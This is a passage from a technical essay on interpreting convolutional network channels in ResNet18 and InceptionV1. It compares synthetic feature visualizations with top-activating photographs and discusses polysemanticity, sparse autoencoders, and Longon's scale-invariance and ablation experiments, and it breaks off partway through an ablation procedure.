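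ResNets trained on 224-pixel images also have a lopsided version of the problem. The first convolution of ResNet18's stage two has a filter 3 positions wide and a stride of 2, and its input is 56 positions wide with one position of padding on each side. The first window includes the padding on the left, but the last window ends at the final real position, so the padding on the right is never used. The bottom padding is unused for the same reason. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the average filters near such layers were visibly asymmetrical in three ResNets. Retraining with 225-pixel images, which use the padding evenly, greatly reduced the asymmetry and raised ResNet18's accuracy from 69.93% to 70.27%.

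These studies show that padding has an effect, but not how many channels it affects. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared each filter's activations along the borders with those in the rest of the grid. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the ResNet-50 layers they plotted, the average was between 0.1 and 0.3, so for most filters the border and the interior looked fairly similar. Only 2.0% of the filters in ResNet-50 and 1.7% in GoogLeNet met their criteria for detecting padding.

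Those percentages depend on the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the count in ResNet-50 from 81 filters to 193. The count also leaves out filters that receive information about the padding through earlier layers rather than directly, such as one that responded along the second row from the top, where it couldn't reach the padding itself. Even so, the centre neuron probably represents most channels fairly well, at least as far as padding is concerned.

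In block 3.1 of ResNet18, only the centre neuron's window fits inside the image, so padding can affect every other neuron in the channel. The centre neuron's top photographs therefore show what the filter responds to without padding. Most researchers want to study the filter in this condition, although most of the channel operates with padding.

Striding causes a different problem. Suppose each neuron in a layer with a stride of 2 fires only when a spot is exactly in the middle of its window. If the windows are centred on even-numbered pixels, a spot on an odd-numbered pixel makes no neuron fire. Azulay and Weiss explain that the activations shift exactly with the image only when the shift is a multiple of the combined stride. In block 3.1 the combined stride is 16 pixels, so even without padding only 1 in 256 possible shifts would meet this condition.

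A photograph's score therefore depends partly on how its content lines up with the grid. Moving the subject by a few pixels could take the photograph out of the top nine. Azulay and Weiss measured how much a one-pixel shift affects the final prediction, using 1,000 validation images. With ordinary crops, the shift changed the top class of a ResNet-50 about 6% of the time. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, it did so 20% of the time. For photographs that closely resembled the training images, the change was close to zero. These results concern the whole classifier, and a single neuron's score may be more stable or less stable.

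More recent measurements also find that position has a modest effect. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of images, filled in the gaps, and pasted the objects back into the centre or top right corner of their original backgrounds. For objects 56 pixels wide, a ResNet-50 was right 38.6% of the time in the centre and 32.5% in the corner. At 112 pixels, the figures were 65.9% and 64.2%. Size mattered much more than position, which suggests that a top-nine set may depend as much on how close the photographer stood as on where the subject was in the frame.

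### Cropping to the receptive field

A full photograph can be misleading because most of it may have had no influence on the score. A first-layer neuron with a 7×7-pixel window receives only about a thousandth of the pixels in a 224×224 photograph. Researchers usually crop the photograph to the neuron's receptive field or grey out everything outside it. They should crop the preprocessed image, since the field's pixel coordinates don't apply to the original file.

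Krishnan and Ramanan's figure of top patches from AlexNet, an earlier network, shows why this helps. One neuron's patches all showed human faces, but they came from photographs labelled helmet, French horn, suit, bathtub and park bench. ImageNet has no general class for people, so a reader could not have told from the labels alone what the photographs had in common. Someone looking at the full photographs might have noticed the faces, or might have looked for a link between the labelled objects instead.

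Cropping becomes less useful with depth because the crops get larger. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) used crops from 7 to 139 pixels wide across the five convolutional layers of the VGG-M network. In ResNet18, the crop for block 3.1 is 211 pixels wide and removes only a thin frame, and from stage four onward cropping removes nothing. Even in earlier blocks, the outer part of the crop usually lies outside the effective receptive field.

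The most useful arrangement shows each full photograph beside its crop, as the online InceptionV1 browser does. The crop shows what activated the neuron, and the full photograph helps people recognise it. For example, a patch of brown fur is easier to identify beside the bear it came from, although the neuron may have received only the fur.

### Which photographs are in the pool

A researcher could instead rank the 1,281,167 training photographs. The top nine would then be 0.0007% of the pool, so they would probably have higher activations and look more alike. But the network's weights were fitted to those photographs, which might partly explain a high activation. The validation set mostly avoids this problem and is quicker to process.

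The training and validation sets overlap. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) counts 890 validation images with near-duplicates in the training set. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) lists 831 training images that exactly duplicate validation images. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), these are copies of 797 validation images, some of which occur more than once in the training set. Those 797 images make up 1.6% of the validation set, so a typical set of nine top-activating images would contain none of them.

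Duplicates within the validation set could do more harm, because they can fill several of the nine places with effectively the same picture. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that a manual inspection found very few near-duplicates, but *Flaws of ImageNet* reports new cases and notes that 68% of the validation photographs in the "planetarium" class (34 of 50) show the same building in Buenos Aires. The two findings may be compatible, since different photographs of one building need not count as near-duplicates. Even so, a channel that responds to domes could easily have nine of these photographs at the top and look like a detector for that building. Showing only one photograph of each scene prevents this.

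The pool also limits what the ranking can show. If a channel responds most strongly to something that ImageNet rarely contains, the top nine images will show something it responds to less strongly. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes are only a rough guide to what its photographs contain. *Activation Atlases* finds many representations of people in InceptionV1, although few classes name them. It also finds that the people in its synthetic images have a uniform skin colour, which its authors suspect reflects the training data. Photographs from the same dataset probably share that imbalance, so they can't correct for it.

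### Why the activation values belong beside the pictures

Every channel has nine top-activating images, however weakly it responds to them. If a channel is silent, all its activations are zero after the ReLU, so sorting them returns nine arbitrary images. The images alone don't show whether a channel is silent or has a strong preference.

Rafegas and colleagues plotted neurons' activations in rank order and found that some neurons responded to almost every image, while others had a few high activations and then a steep drop. For example, two channels might both have a highest activation of 10, but the ninth-ranked photograph might score 9.4 in one and 3.1 in the other. All nine photographs are good examples of what activates the first channel, but in the second channel the last few may have little to do with what made the top one score so high.

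To deal with this, Rafegas and colleagues divided each activation by the neuron's maximum and kept only images above 70% of it, up to a limit of 100. They also used these relative activations to measure how strongly a neuron prefers particular classes:

γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

N is the number of images kept, and M is the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the total relative activation. The index is 1 if one class is enough and 0 if it takes as many classes as there are images. The index has the same weaknesses as the ranking. For example, the dome channel would score 1 if all the images kept for it showed the Buenos Aires planetarium.

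Printing the activation under each photograph, along with its class label, takes almost no space and lets readers see where the scores drop.

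## Reading the two kinds of image together

A photograph that strongly excites a centre neuron usually contains more than the neuron responds to. If most of the top nine photographs show dogs on grass, the neuron could be responding to the dogs, the grass or a combination, and the photographs alone don't show which. *Feature Visualization* argued in 2017 that optimisation can help because it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them.

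Gradient ascent starts from noise, which contains neither dogs nor grass. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) take this to show that what appears in the finished image causes the neuron to fire, since the optimiser added all of it to make the neuron fire more. If the image shows fur but no grass, then fur is enough to excite the neuron and grass isn't necessary.

This reasoning requires that only the activation shaped the content. Random noise and jitter come fairly close to meeting that requirement. Some other methods produce the image with a second network trained to make realistic pictures, and *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear which network the content came from. The conclusion is also narrow, because although fur may be enough to excite the neuron in a synthetic image, something else might excite it too, and might do so far more often in photographs.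 Researchers have since run controlled trials to test whether the images help people identify causes at all.

Unlike the synthetic image, the photographs show which kinds of content excite the neuron in practice, how varied that content is, and what produces weaker activations. *Feature Visualization* places both methods on a scale of how tightly they constrain the image, from unconstrained optimisation at one end to choosing from a set of photographs at the other. A synthetic image made with jitter and similar measures lies in between. Choosing from photographs brings back the misleading correlations that optimisation was meant to remove.

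### Fur, balls, and a mixture of cats and cars

In *Feature Visualization*, the ordinary synthetic image for channel 143 of InceptionV1's mixed4a layer has two eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. When the researchers added a diversity term to vary the images, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. They therefore widened their interpretation to fur texture, and the photographs were broadly consistent with it.

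One of those photographs shows a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Viewed beside the synthetic images, it is the most useful photograph in the set, because it shows the texture on something other than a dog. Someone with only the photographs might dismiss it as a mistake by the network.

Channel 9 of mixed5a responds to balls. The varied synthetic images and the photographs show several types of ball that look quite different, whereas a single synthetic image might suggest only one. Together, the two kinds of image support "balls" as a description, but they don't show whether the channel would respond as strongly to an orange or a globe.

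A synthetic image of a cat's face would, on its own, make channel 55 of mixed4e look like a cat detector. The varied images from 2017 showed cats, foxes and car bodies. The photographs alone could be explained by a hidden similarity, such as headlights that resemble eyes. Olah and colleagues rejected that explanation in *Zoom In* because the synthetic images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than some subtle shared feature. They listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars for this channel, but not foxes, so there is no agreed list of what even this much-studied channel responds to.

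Such mixtures become more common with depth. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* first notes channels with several unrelated concepts in mixed4d, and recommends checking both the varied images and the photographs from that layer on. It describes a mixed4e channel that responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments. By mixed5b, most of the synthetic images are "nonsensical collages". These are chosen examples, so they don't show what share of channels a single image would misrepresent.

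### Facets and polysemantic channels

The ball channel responds to facets, which are visually different forms of the same feature, such as a football and a golf ball. The cat-and-car channel is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated kinds of content. The glossary of *Zoom In* uses "multifaceted" for both cases, so a reader can't assume that a multifaceted channel has a single meaning.

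To distinguish facets from polysemanticity, a researcher can look for a property that would explain all the photographs and show the channel an image with that property but none of the familiar objects. This could be a patterned sphere that belongs to no sport for the ball channel, or two shiny discs side by side for the cat-and-car channel. If the property alone excites the channel about as strongly as the photographs do, the different contents are facets. If it has little effect, the channel is probably polysemantic.

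The test can fail because nobody has thought of the right property. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes channel 406 of mixed4a, which seemed to respond to upward-facing curves and, confusingly, to two other angles. The photographs showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and a tilted circle explains all three responses.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) also compared how different contents reach a channel. They took the 100 images that most activated each channel in a late layer of several ResNets. For each image, they multiplied every lower-layer activation by its gradient to estimate its contribution, then sorted the images into two groups by these contributions. One ResNet-50 channel's images split into lipstick and boars. Another's split into white spots on dark round objects and more facet-like white spots on birds' wings.

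The sorting method always returns two groups, even for a channel with one meaning. Dreyer and colleagues therefore used CLIP, a separate network that gives similar images similar numerical descriptions, to measure how far apart the groups were. They did not check the results with people.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turn the comparison into a formal criterion. A channel c that matters for two classes, t₁ and t₂, counts as polysemantic if

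cos(r(c, t₁), r(c, t₂)) < γ

Here r(c, t) lists the average contribution of each lower-layer channel to c over the training images of class t. The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Hesse and colleagues set γ at 0.5 because almost all pairs of classes below that value had very different meanings according to WordNet, a database of word relations. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a cosine of 0.47, which is only just below the cut-off even though the two subjects are very different.

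They then replaced each polysemantic channel with two copies, each keeping only the incoming weights relevant to one class, and added a third channel to preserve the network's output. Across all the channels they split, the copy meant for the class in the image averaged 114% of the original activation for one class and 125% for the other. The other copy averaged −9% and −21%. The synthetic image for the original channel 1660 mixed clock parts with cauliflower patterns. After the split, each copy's image showed mainly one of them, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock image.

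However, images that activate a channel through separate pathways can still show related content. Olah and colleagues found in 2020 that InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways and then combines them. Grouping the combined channel's images by lower-layer contributions could split them in two, although both groups would show dog heads. These contributions can reveal how many pathways lead to a channel, but someone still has to judge whether the groups belong together.

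### Three ways to see more of what a channel responds to

To apply the diversity term, the program computes a table G for each synthetic image, known as a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in the layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] × layer[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y

An entry is large if the two channels are strongly active at the same positions. The diversity term then compares the tables of all the images, written out as vectors:

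C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ × ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Each fraction is the cosine between the tables of images a and b. Four identical images give 12 ordered pairs with a cosine of 1, so C is −12. The optimiser raises C and the activation together, which makes the images less alike while keeping the activation high. Because G adds up all positions, moving the same patch of fur to another corner barely changes it, so the optimiser has to change the kind of content.

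The diversity term weakens the causal argument, since the optimiser adds some content only to make the images differ. *Feature Visualization* reports that this can produce unrelated details, such as eyes, and unnatural variety. The images for the ball channel, for example, do not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. One way to check a suspicious detail is to paint over it and measure the activation again.

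Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, use photographs to find the facets first. For a channel in a hidden layer, the procedure is:

1. Collect the 1,000 validation images, or patches of them, that excite it most.
2. Describe each one by the activations of all channels at one position of the grid.
3. Reduce these descriptions to points on a plane, with similar images close together.
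4. Divide the points into a chosen number of groups.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the middle of each group, and start gradient ascent from that average instead of from noise.

Nguyen and colleagues applied this to a network similar to AlexNet. The first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they also showed different numbers and kinds of object. This trend was not measured and is only an impression from published examples that were picked by hand.

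The visualisation of one unit in a later layer looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most also included whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might respond to "something underwater". They could not tell whether this was one abstract concept or several, even after trying two other methods of tracing the activation back to the image. The layer is fully connected, so it has no grid or centre neuron, but the same doubt arises with deep convolutional channels.

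Starting from photographs also affects the causal argument, because the initial image already contains some content. Nguyen and colleagues found that optimisation often kept the colours and general scene of the starting image but changed the details. Sometimes the starting image made no difference. For one unit, an average image showing a white photocopier and another showing a truck both turned into a yellow dog. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups, so the method can't determine how many facets a channel has.

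Photographs with lower activations can show content that is absent from the top nine. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divided the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and took random photographs from each. This requires no further optimisation, because it reuses the activations already computed for the ranking.

### How far the curve detectors have been checked

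Researchers have checked few channels as thoroughly as the curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. Each responds to curves in a particular orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. The synthetic images always showed curves, even when the optimisation included a diversity term. The top-activating photographs also showed curves, but many of those for channel 379 were of clocks, so someone who saw only the photographs could have mistaken it for a clock detector.

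Cammarata and colleagues looked at photographs across this channel's full range of pre-ReLU activations. Strong activations came from clear curves in the right orientation, and weak positive ones from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Most images with activations near zero had straight lines or no curves. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The wrong curve therefore suppresses the channel more than no curve does, which neither the synthetic image nor the top nine photographs could have shown.

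Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand as curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image or opposing curve, without seeing their activations. His labels matched the activations well at the top of the range but less well lower down, where many images labelled "unrelated" still excited the channel a little. The channel is active in only 11% of cases, and weak activations are far more common than strong ones.

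To decide how much the weak cases matter, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's total output. Part of the remaining 45% is probably labelling error, because they found faint curves in many of the images labelled "unrelated" when they traced the activations back through the previous layer. The labels came from one person, an author who had trouble with afterimages after looking at so many curves.

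The remaining tests did not depend on what ImageNet contains. Artificial curves drawn on plain backgrounds raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average, which shows that the channels do not need clocks to respond. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one curve detector gradually stopped responding and the next one started. They also found that the channels' incoming weights form a procedure for detecting curves, and that later channels use the output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the new detectors behaved much like the originals.

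All these tests supported the first reading. Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics at first glance, and they regard a synthetic image and photographs together as strong evidence of what a neuron does. But curves are easy to recognise and draw, and these channels are only a few layers from the pixels. The researchers chose them partly for that reason, and the work still took months rather than the week they had expected. Agreement between the two kinds of image may be less reliable for deeper channels, where few of these tests are practical.

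Barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of the artificial curves could shift the activation by several standard deviations. A description such as "responds to curves" can therefore be correct in general and still fail to predict the response to a particular image.

### When a channel is the wrong thing to inspect

The cat-and-car channel raises the possibility that the network doesn't store one feature per channel. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1 in 2020. A channel in its mixed4c layer responds to cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equivalent channel and instead spreads its car information over several channels that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has channels.

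In an invented example, each of four channels responds to one breed of dog, and a car excites all four weakly. A later neuron adds the four activations, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU.

| Content at one position | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Channel D | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Terrier and poodle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

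The later neuron detects the car without a car channel. It makes a mistake when two breeds occupy the same position, but this will seldom happen. The top nine photographs for channel A would all show terriers, because terriers activate it twice as strongly as cars, and the synthetic image would probably show a terrier too. The two kinds of image would then agree, but neither would show that the channel also responds to cars. Photographs from the middle of the activation range would include the cars.

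A polysemantic channel isn't proof of superposition, though. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that polysemanticity concerns a single neuron while superposition concerns a whole layer, and that even neurons in an untrained network may be polysemantic.

If features are combinations of channels, a researcher needs a way to find the combinations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another network's activations. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it looks for

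h ≈ Dz, where z = σ(W h + b) and most entries of z are zero

In a convolutional layer, h is the list of all channels' activations at one grid position. Each column of D is a combination of channels, z gives the strength of each combination, and σ is a simple function such as a ReLU. D has more columns than the layer has channels. Training typically minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing h, while the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. The researcher can then treat an entry of z like a channel, making a synthetic image that raises its value at the middle of the grid and ranking photographs by that value.

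In 2024, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's first five main layers. In mixed3b, Gorton found curve detectors for orientations that no single channel covered. A channel that responded to object boundaries with fur on one side separated into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Another channel, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, separated mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased λ, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This suggests that the mixed feature was a flaw in the decomposition, but also that the features found depend on the researcher's choice of λ. Gorton's report is an early one and presents these cases as examples, without a systematic count.

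Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extends the work to layers mixed4a to mixed4e. This version keeps only the 32 largest entries of z at each position, so it needs no second term. Bozoukov found features for animals in particular poses, animal body parts and dog breeds. The synthetic images were often too abstract to interpret alone, but the photographs usually clarified them. Both kinds of image were therefore still needed after the change of unit. Like Gorton, Bozoukov offers selected examples.

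More recent research tries to measure whether these features have a single meaning. One common score uses a separate image network to measure the similarity between the images that excite a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that larger autoencoders yield more high-scoring features. But a feature that responds to many kinds of ball could score lower than one that responds only to golf balls, even though both are coherent. The score also depends on the separate network, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes an alternative that doesn't need one.

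*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) objects that explanations drawn from top-activating images rest on correlation rather than causal evidence. It proposes changing the feature inside the network and having a language model describe the effect. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that top-activating images may also fail when a feature isn't confined to one part of the picture. Both papers study vision encoders or transformers rather than InceptionV1, but the objection applies equally to convolutional channels.

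Sparse autoencoders also have drawbacks. Hesse and colleagues note that these autoencoders only approximate the original network and don't explain its individual neurons. *SALVE* (2025) trains one on the final average pooling layer of a ResNet18 adapted to a smaller dataset. That layer averages over the grid, so its features have no centre neuron. Inspecting a channel remains the simpler starting point, as long as the reader treats a clear result as provisional.

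### A reading procedure

1. Check that the synthetic image and the photographs use the same layer, position and pre- or post-ReLU activation. Compare their activations. If the unshifted synthetic image scores below the top photographs, repeat the optimisation before interpreting it.
2. Write a description of the synthetic image before looking at the photographs. Ideally, someone else describes the photographs separately, cropped to the receptive field.
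3. List what all nine photographs share, and give special attention to any odd one out, such as the spoon among the dogs.
4. If the descriptions agree, treat the shared content as a working description. Then look at photographs from ten activation intervals for a second kind of content, and try at least one image that could prove the description wrong.
5. If the synthetic image matches only some of the photographs, make more images with a diversity term or from groups of photographs. Look for a property that covers every case and test it on its own, to tell facets from a polysemantic channel.
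6. If the photographs share something that the synthetic image lacks, as with the clocks, test images that contain one without the other.
7. If the two have nothing in common, try several restarts and different jitter first. Low activations for all the photographs may mean that ImageNet has few good examples of what excites the neuron. If the conflict remains, check whether a sparse autoencoder separates the contents, and leave the channel unnamed if it doesn't.
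8. Report the description with the range of activations it covers and the number of photographs that fit it. "Fur texture in eight of the top nine, not checked below half the maximum" is more useful than "dog detector".

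## How the images were used to study channels in ResNet18

Longon's two papers on ResNet18 use the synthetic image of a centre neuron for measurement as well as visualisation. The method is to make the image that most excites a channel at one point in a block, show it to the same channel at another point, and record the activation. The 2024 preprint uses these activations to describe how each block changes its channels. The April 2025 paper uses them to look for channels that respond to the same pattern at different sizes, then removes those channels to test whether the network recognises objects less well.

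### What a block does to a channel

The residual stream adds each block's input to the block's own output, channel by channel. For one channel's centre neuron and an image X, let In(X) be the activation at the block's input, Pre(X) the activation before the sum and Post(X) the activation after it:

Post(X) = ReLU(In(X) + Pre(X))

The study compares channel 80 at the input with channel 80 before the sum because the network adds the two together, and later blocks receive only the total. In a network without shortcuts, channels with the same number in successive layers have no special connection, because each filter reads every channel of its input. The convolutions in ResNet18 also read every channel, so the two channels need not resemble each other. In blocks 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, which halve the grid, In is the output of the shortcut's own convolution.

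Let u be the synthetic image for the centre neuron at the input, and v the one for the centre neuron before the sum. Longon compared the two in 2024 with a mix ratio:

mix ratio = Post(u) / Post(v)

Three invented channels show the range of possible results.

| Invented channel | Response to u (In + Pre = Post) | Response to v (In + Pre = Post) | Mix ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 9 + 1 = 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 0.83 |
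| Skip | 9 + 0 = 9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Overwrite | 9 − 7 = 2 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0.2 |

In the skip channel, the input's pattern passes through the block almost unchanged. In the overwrite channel, the block cancels the input's pattern and replaces it with its own. The mix channel responds to either pattern.

Most channels in the three blocks that halve the grid had low ratios, so those blocks mainly overwrite. Blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 had a wider spread. All channels in block 4.1 had ratios in the lowest bin, from 0 to 0.25, even though that block doesn't halve the grid.

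The network's weights support this reading. In blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, channels with higher ratios had smaller weights in the block's second convolution and in the normalisation step after it. A block with small weights adds little to its input, which is what a skip requires. This evidence doesn't depend on how well the optimisation worked.

It is less clear how a block erases its input. Many channels had a negative pre-sum activation on the input's image, as in the overwrite row, but these included many skip channels. Longon then correlated input and pre-sum activations across the validation photographs that excited each channel's input. The correlations were more negative for overwrite channels than for skip channels in block 3.1, but not in blocks 1.1 and 2.1.

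When an image is used to measure a channel, a failed optimisation causes a measurement error. If gradient ascent had found a poorer image u for the mix channel, so that Post(u) was 5 instead of 10, the ratio would be 0.42 and the channel would look more like an overwrite channel. Longon reduced the jitter in early blocks to avoid such errors.

### Looking for one pattern at two sizes

A channel is scale-invariant if it responds about equally to a pattern at different sizes. Olah and colleagues had already found sets of channels in InceptionV1 that respond to the same pattern, each at a different size, which is called scale equivariance. Adding a small-pattern detector to a large-pattern detector would produce a scale-invariant channel, and the residual stream does this kind of addition in every block. Longon assumed that the smaller version would be at the block's input, where receptive fields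 are smaller until they cover the whole image.

In 2025 a channel had to meet two criteria:

(1) ReLU(Pre(u)) < Pre(S(u))

(2) 2/3 < Post(u) / Post(v) < 3/2

The operation S crops the image to its central 112 by 112 pixels and enlarges them to 224 by 224, which doubles the size of whatever remains. Criterion 1 therefore requires that enlarging the input's image raises the pre-sum activation. The ReLU on the left prevents a channel from passing just because a negative activation became less negative. Criterion 2 requires a mix ratio close to 1.

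If enlarging u raises the pre-sum activation of the invented mix channel from 1 to 4, the channel meets criterion 1 because 1 is less than 4, and criterion 2 because 10/12 is 0.83. If the enlarged image gave only 0.5, the channel would fail criterion 1, although its mix ratio would be the same. It would respond to two patterns, but there would be no sign that one was a larger copy of the other.

Criterion 1 is lenient, since a rise from 1 to 1.1 would be enough. Enlarging the image also smooths it, because each new pixel is an average of its neighbours, so a channel that only responds more strongly to smoother images could pass. This risk is probably greatest in blocks 1.1 and 2.0, where Longon used no jitter to suppress fine noise. Blurring u without enlarging it would show how much of the rise comes from smoothing.

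The 2024 preprint had a third criterion, which tested the opposite direction:

(3) ReLU(In(v)) < In(S⁻¹(v))

Here S⁻¹ shrinks the image to 112 by 112 pixels and fills the space around it with reflections. To pass this test, a channel's input activation had to rise when the pre-sum image was shrunk. A general preference for smooth images would not explain such a rise. The invented channel would also pass this test if shrinking v raised its input activation from 2 to 5. Longon also ranked the channels by the sum of the two gains, each divided by the relevant neuron's activation on its own image. The invented channel would score (4 − 1)/10 + (5 − 2)/9 = 0.63.

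The 2025 paper dropped the third criterion. The table lists that paper's counts beside the results of a stricter 2024 check, which required channels to pass with photographs as well as synthetic images.

| Block | Channels in block | Passed in 2025 | Share of block | Passed both versions in 2024 | Of these, passed again in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 128 | 2 | 1.6% | 4 | 1 |
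| 2.1 | 128 | 23 | 18% | 9 | 5 |
| 3.1 | 256 | 46 | 18% | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 576 | 77 | 13% | 23 | 14 |

No channel in blocks 3.0, 4.0 or 4.1 passed in either year. In 2024 Longon left out the mix ratio to see whether overwriting was the reason. An appreciable share of the channels in block 3.0 then passed, though fewer than in the neighbouring blocks. Only a few passed in 4.0 and 4.1. The last two blocks therefore seem to lack pairs of small and large patterns, perhaps because their receptive fields are about as big as the image.

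These counts have no baseline. Some channels will pass by chance, and Longon acknowledged in 2024 that the criteria were insufficient and probably let in false positives. Applying the criteria to mismatched pairs, such as channel 80 at the input and channel 81 before the sum, would give an estimate of how many channels pass by chance.

### What the photographs add

Longon finds scale invariance most vivid in the displays for block 3.1. Channels 29, 113 and 178 show cylinders at particular angles, and channel 215 shows a complex curve. As with the spots of channel 80, each pattern is smaller in the input column than in the pre-sum column. Longon says this judgement is subjective.

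The top nine photographs at the input and the top nine before the sum have none in common. The top nine after the sum often include some from each set, along with photographs in neither. Longon would expect this of a scale-invariant channel, but the lack of overlap between the first two sets is weak evidence. Unrelated channels would normally show no overlap either, since two random sets of nine from 50,000 photographs would share one only about once in 600 cases.

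The mixture after the sum results largely from the addition. Suppose one photograph scores 10 at the input and 1 before the sum, while another scores 7 at both. The second has the higher total, 14 against 11, and could be in the top nine after the sum without appearing in either of the other sets. Checking whether the photographs in those two sets show the same pattern at different sizes would be more informative, but the 2025 paper leaves work on natural images for later.

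In the 2024 preprint, Longon had also tested all three criteria with the top nine photographs in place of each synthetic image, averaging the nine activations. 23 channels passed both versions. Noise and other by-products of gradient ascent can't explain the result with photographs, but it is still not conclusive, because enlarging the middle of a photograph also removes the background and changes which part of the subject the neuron receives.

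The 2025 paper selected 77 channels, up from 23 in 2024, but it used fewer criteria and did not repeat the check with photographs, so the increase does not mean that the evidence grew stronger. The two lists also suggest that the selection is unstable. The 2025 criteria are two of the three from 2024, so all 23 channels would have passed again if the synthetic images had been identical, but only 14 did. The channels missing from the 2025 list include channel 25 of block 3.1, one of three examples in the preprint's opening figure, and channel 15 of block 2.0, whose images had shown small and large black dots.

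The most likely cause is randomness in the optimisation, although a software change could have had the same effect. Running the optimisation several times for each channel would make the selection more reliable, because a paper could then report how often each channel passed.

### Why ablation is a separate kind of evidence

Even a scale-invariant channel might contribute nothing to recognition. Synthetic images and photographs show what excites a channel, but not what later layers do with its output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) call the first the receptive field and the second the projective field. They point out that a highly active unit can lower the network's output for a class, which its activation alone would not reveal.

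Ablation tests the projective side by removing a component and measuring what the network loses. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the component's values to zero, from mean ablation, which sets them to their average over a dataset. If a channel's typical activation is 5, a constant zero may be an input that later layers never received in training, so the damage may partly be due to the unusual input. Setting the channel to a constant 5 also removes all its variation but is usually less disruptive.

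Melander and colleagues estimated how much each channel in ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top output for each validation image, and used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contributed together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely related to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. Across classes, this method needed to remove fewer channels to eliminate a class than a method that chose them by activation. The channels that respond most strongly to a subject are therefore not necessarily the ones that contribute most to classifying it.

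*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (Huang, 2026) studied attention heads in language models, but its reasoning about ablation also applies to channels. Removing almost any component does some damage, so researchers need to compare the damage from removing their chosen components with the damage from removing random ones in the same layers. They should also choose the components on different data from the data they test them on.

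Showing that a component serves a specific ability is harder still. Huang found five heads that, when removed, hurt performance on a copying task far more than removing random heads did. The evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was only suggestive (p = 0.078), and it weakened in a larger run (p = 0.274). Measuring only accuracy can also miss real effects, because a network may become less confident without changing its answer.

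A negative result is also hard to interpret. Removing a component may have little effect because other components carry the same information, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out.

### Removing the scale-invariant channels

Longon carried out an ablation experiment on blocks 2.1 and 3.1, which had the highest proportions of passing channels:

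1. For each channel, average the centre neuron's post-sum activation over the validation set.
2. Overwrite the channel with that average at every position of the grid. Do this for all the passing channels in the block at once, 23 in block 2.1 or 46 in block 3.1.
3. Enlarge every validation photograph by the same amount and measure how often the network's first answer is correct.
4. Repeat with an equal number of randomly chosen channels that did not pass the criteria.

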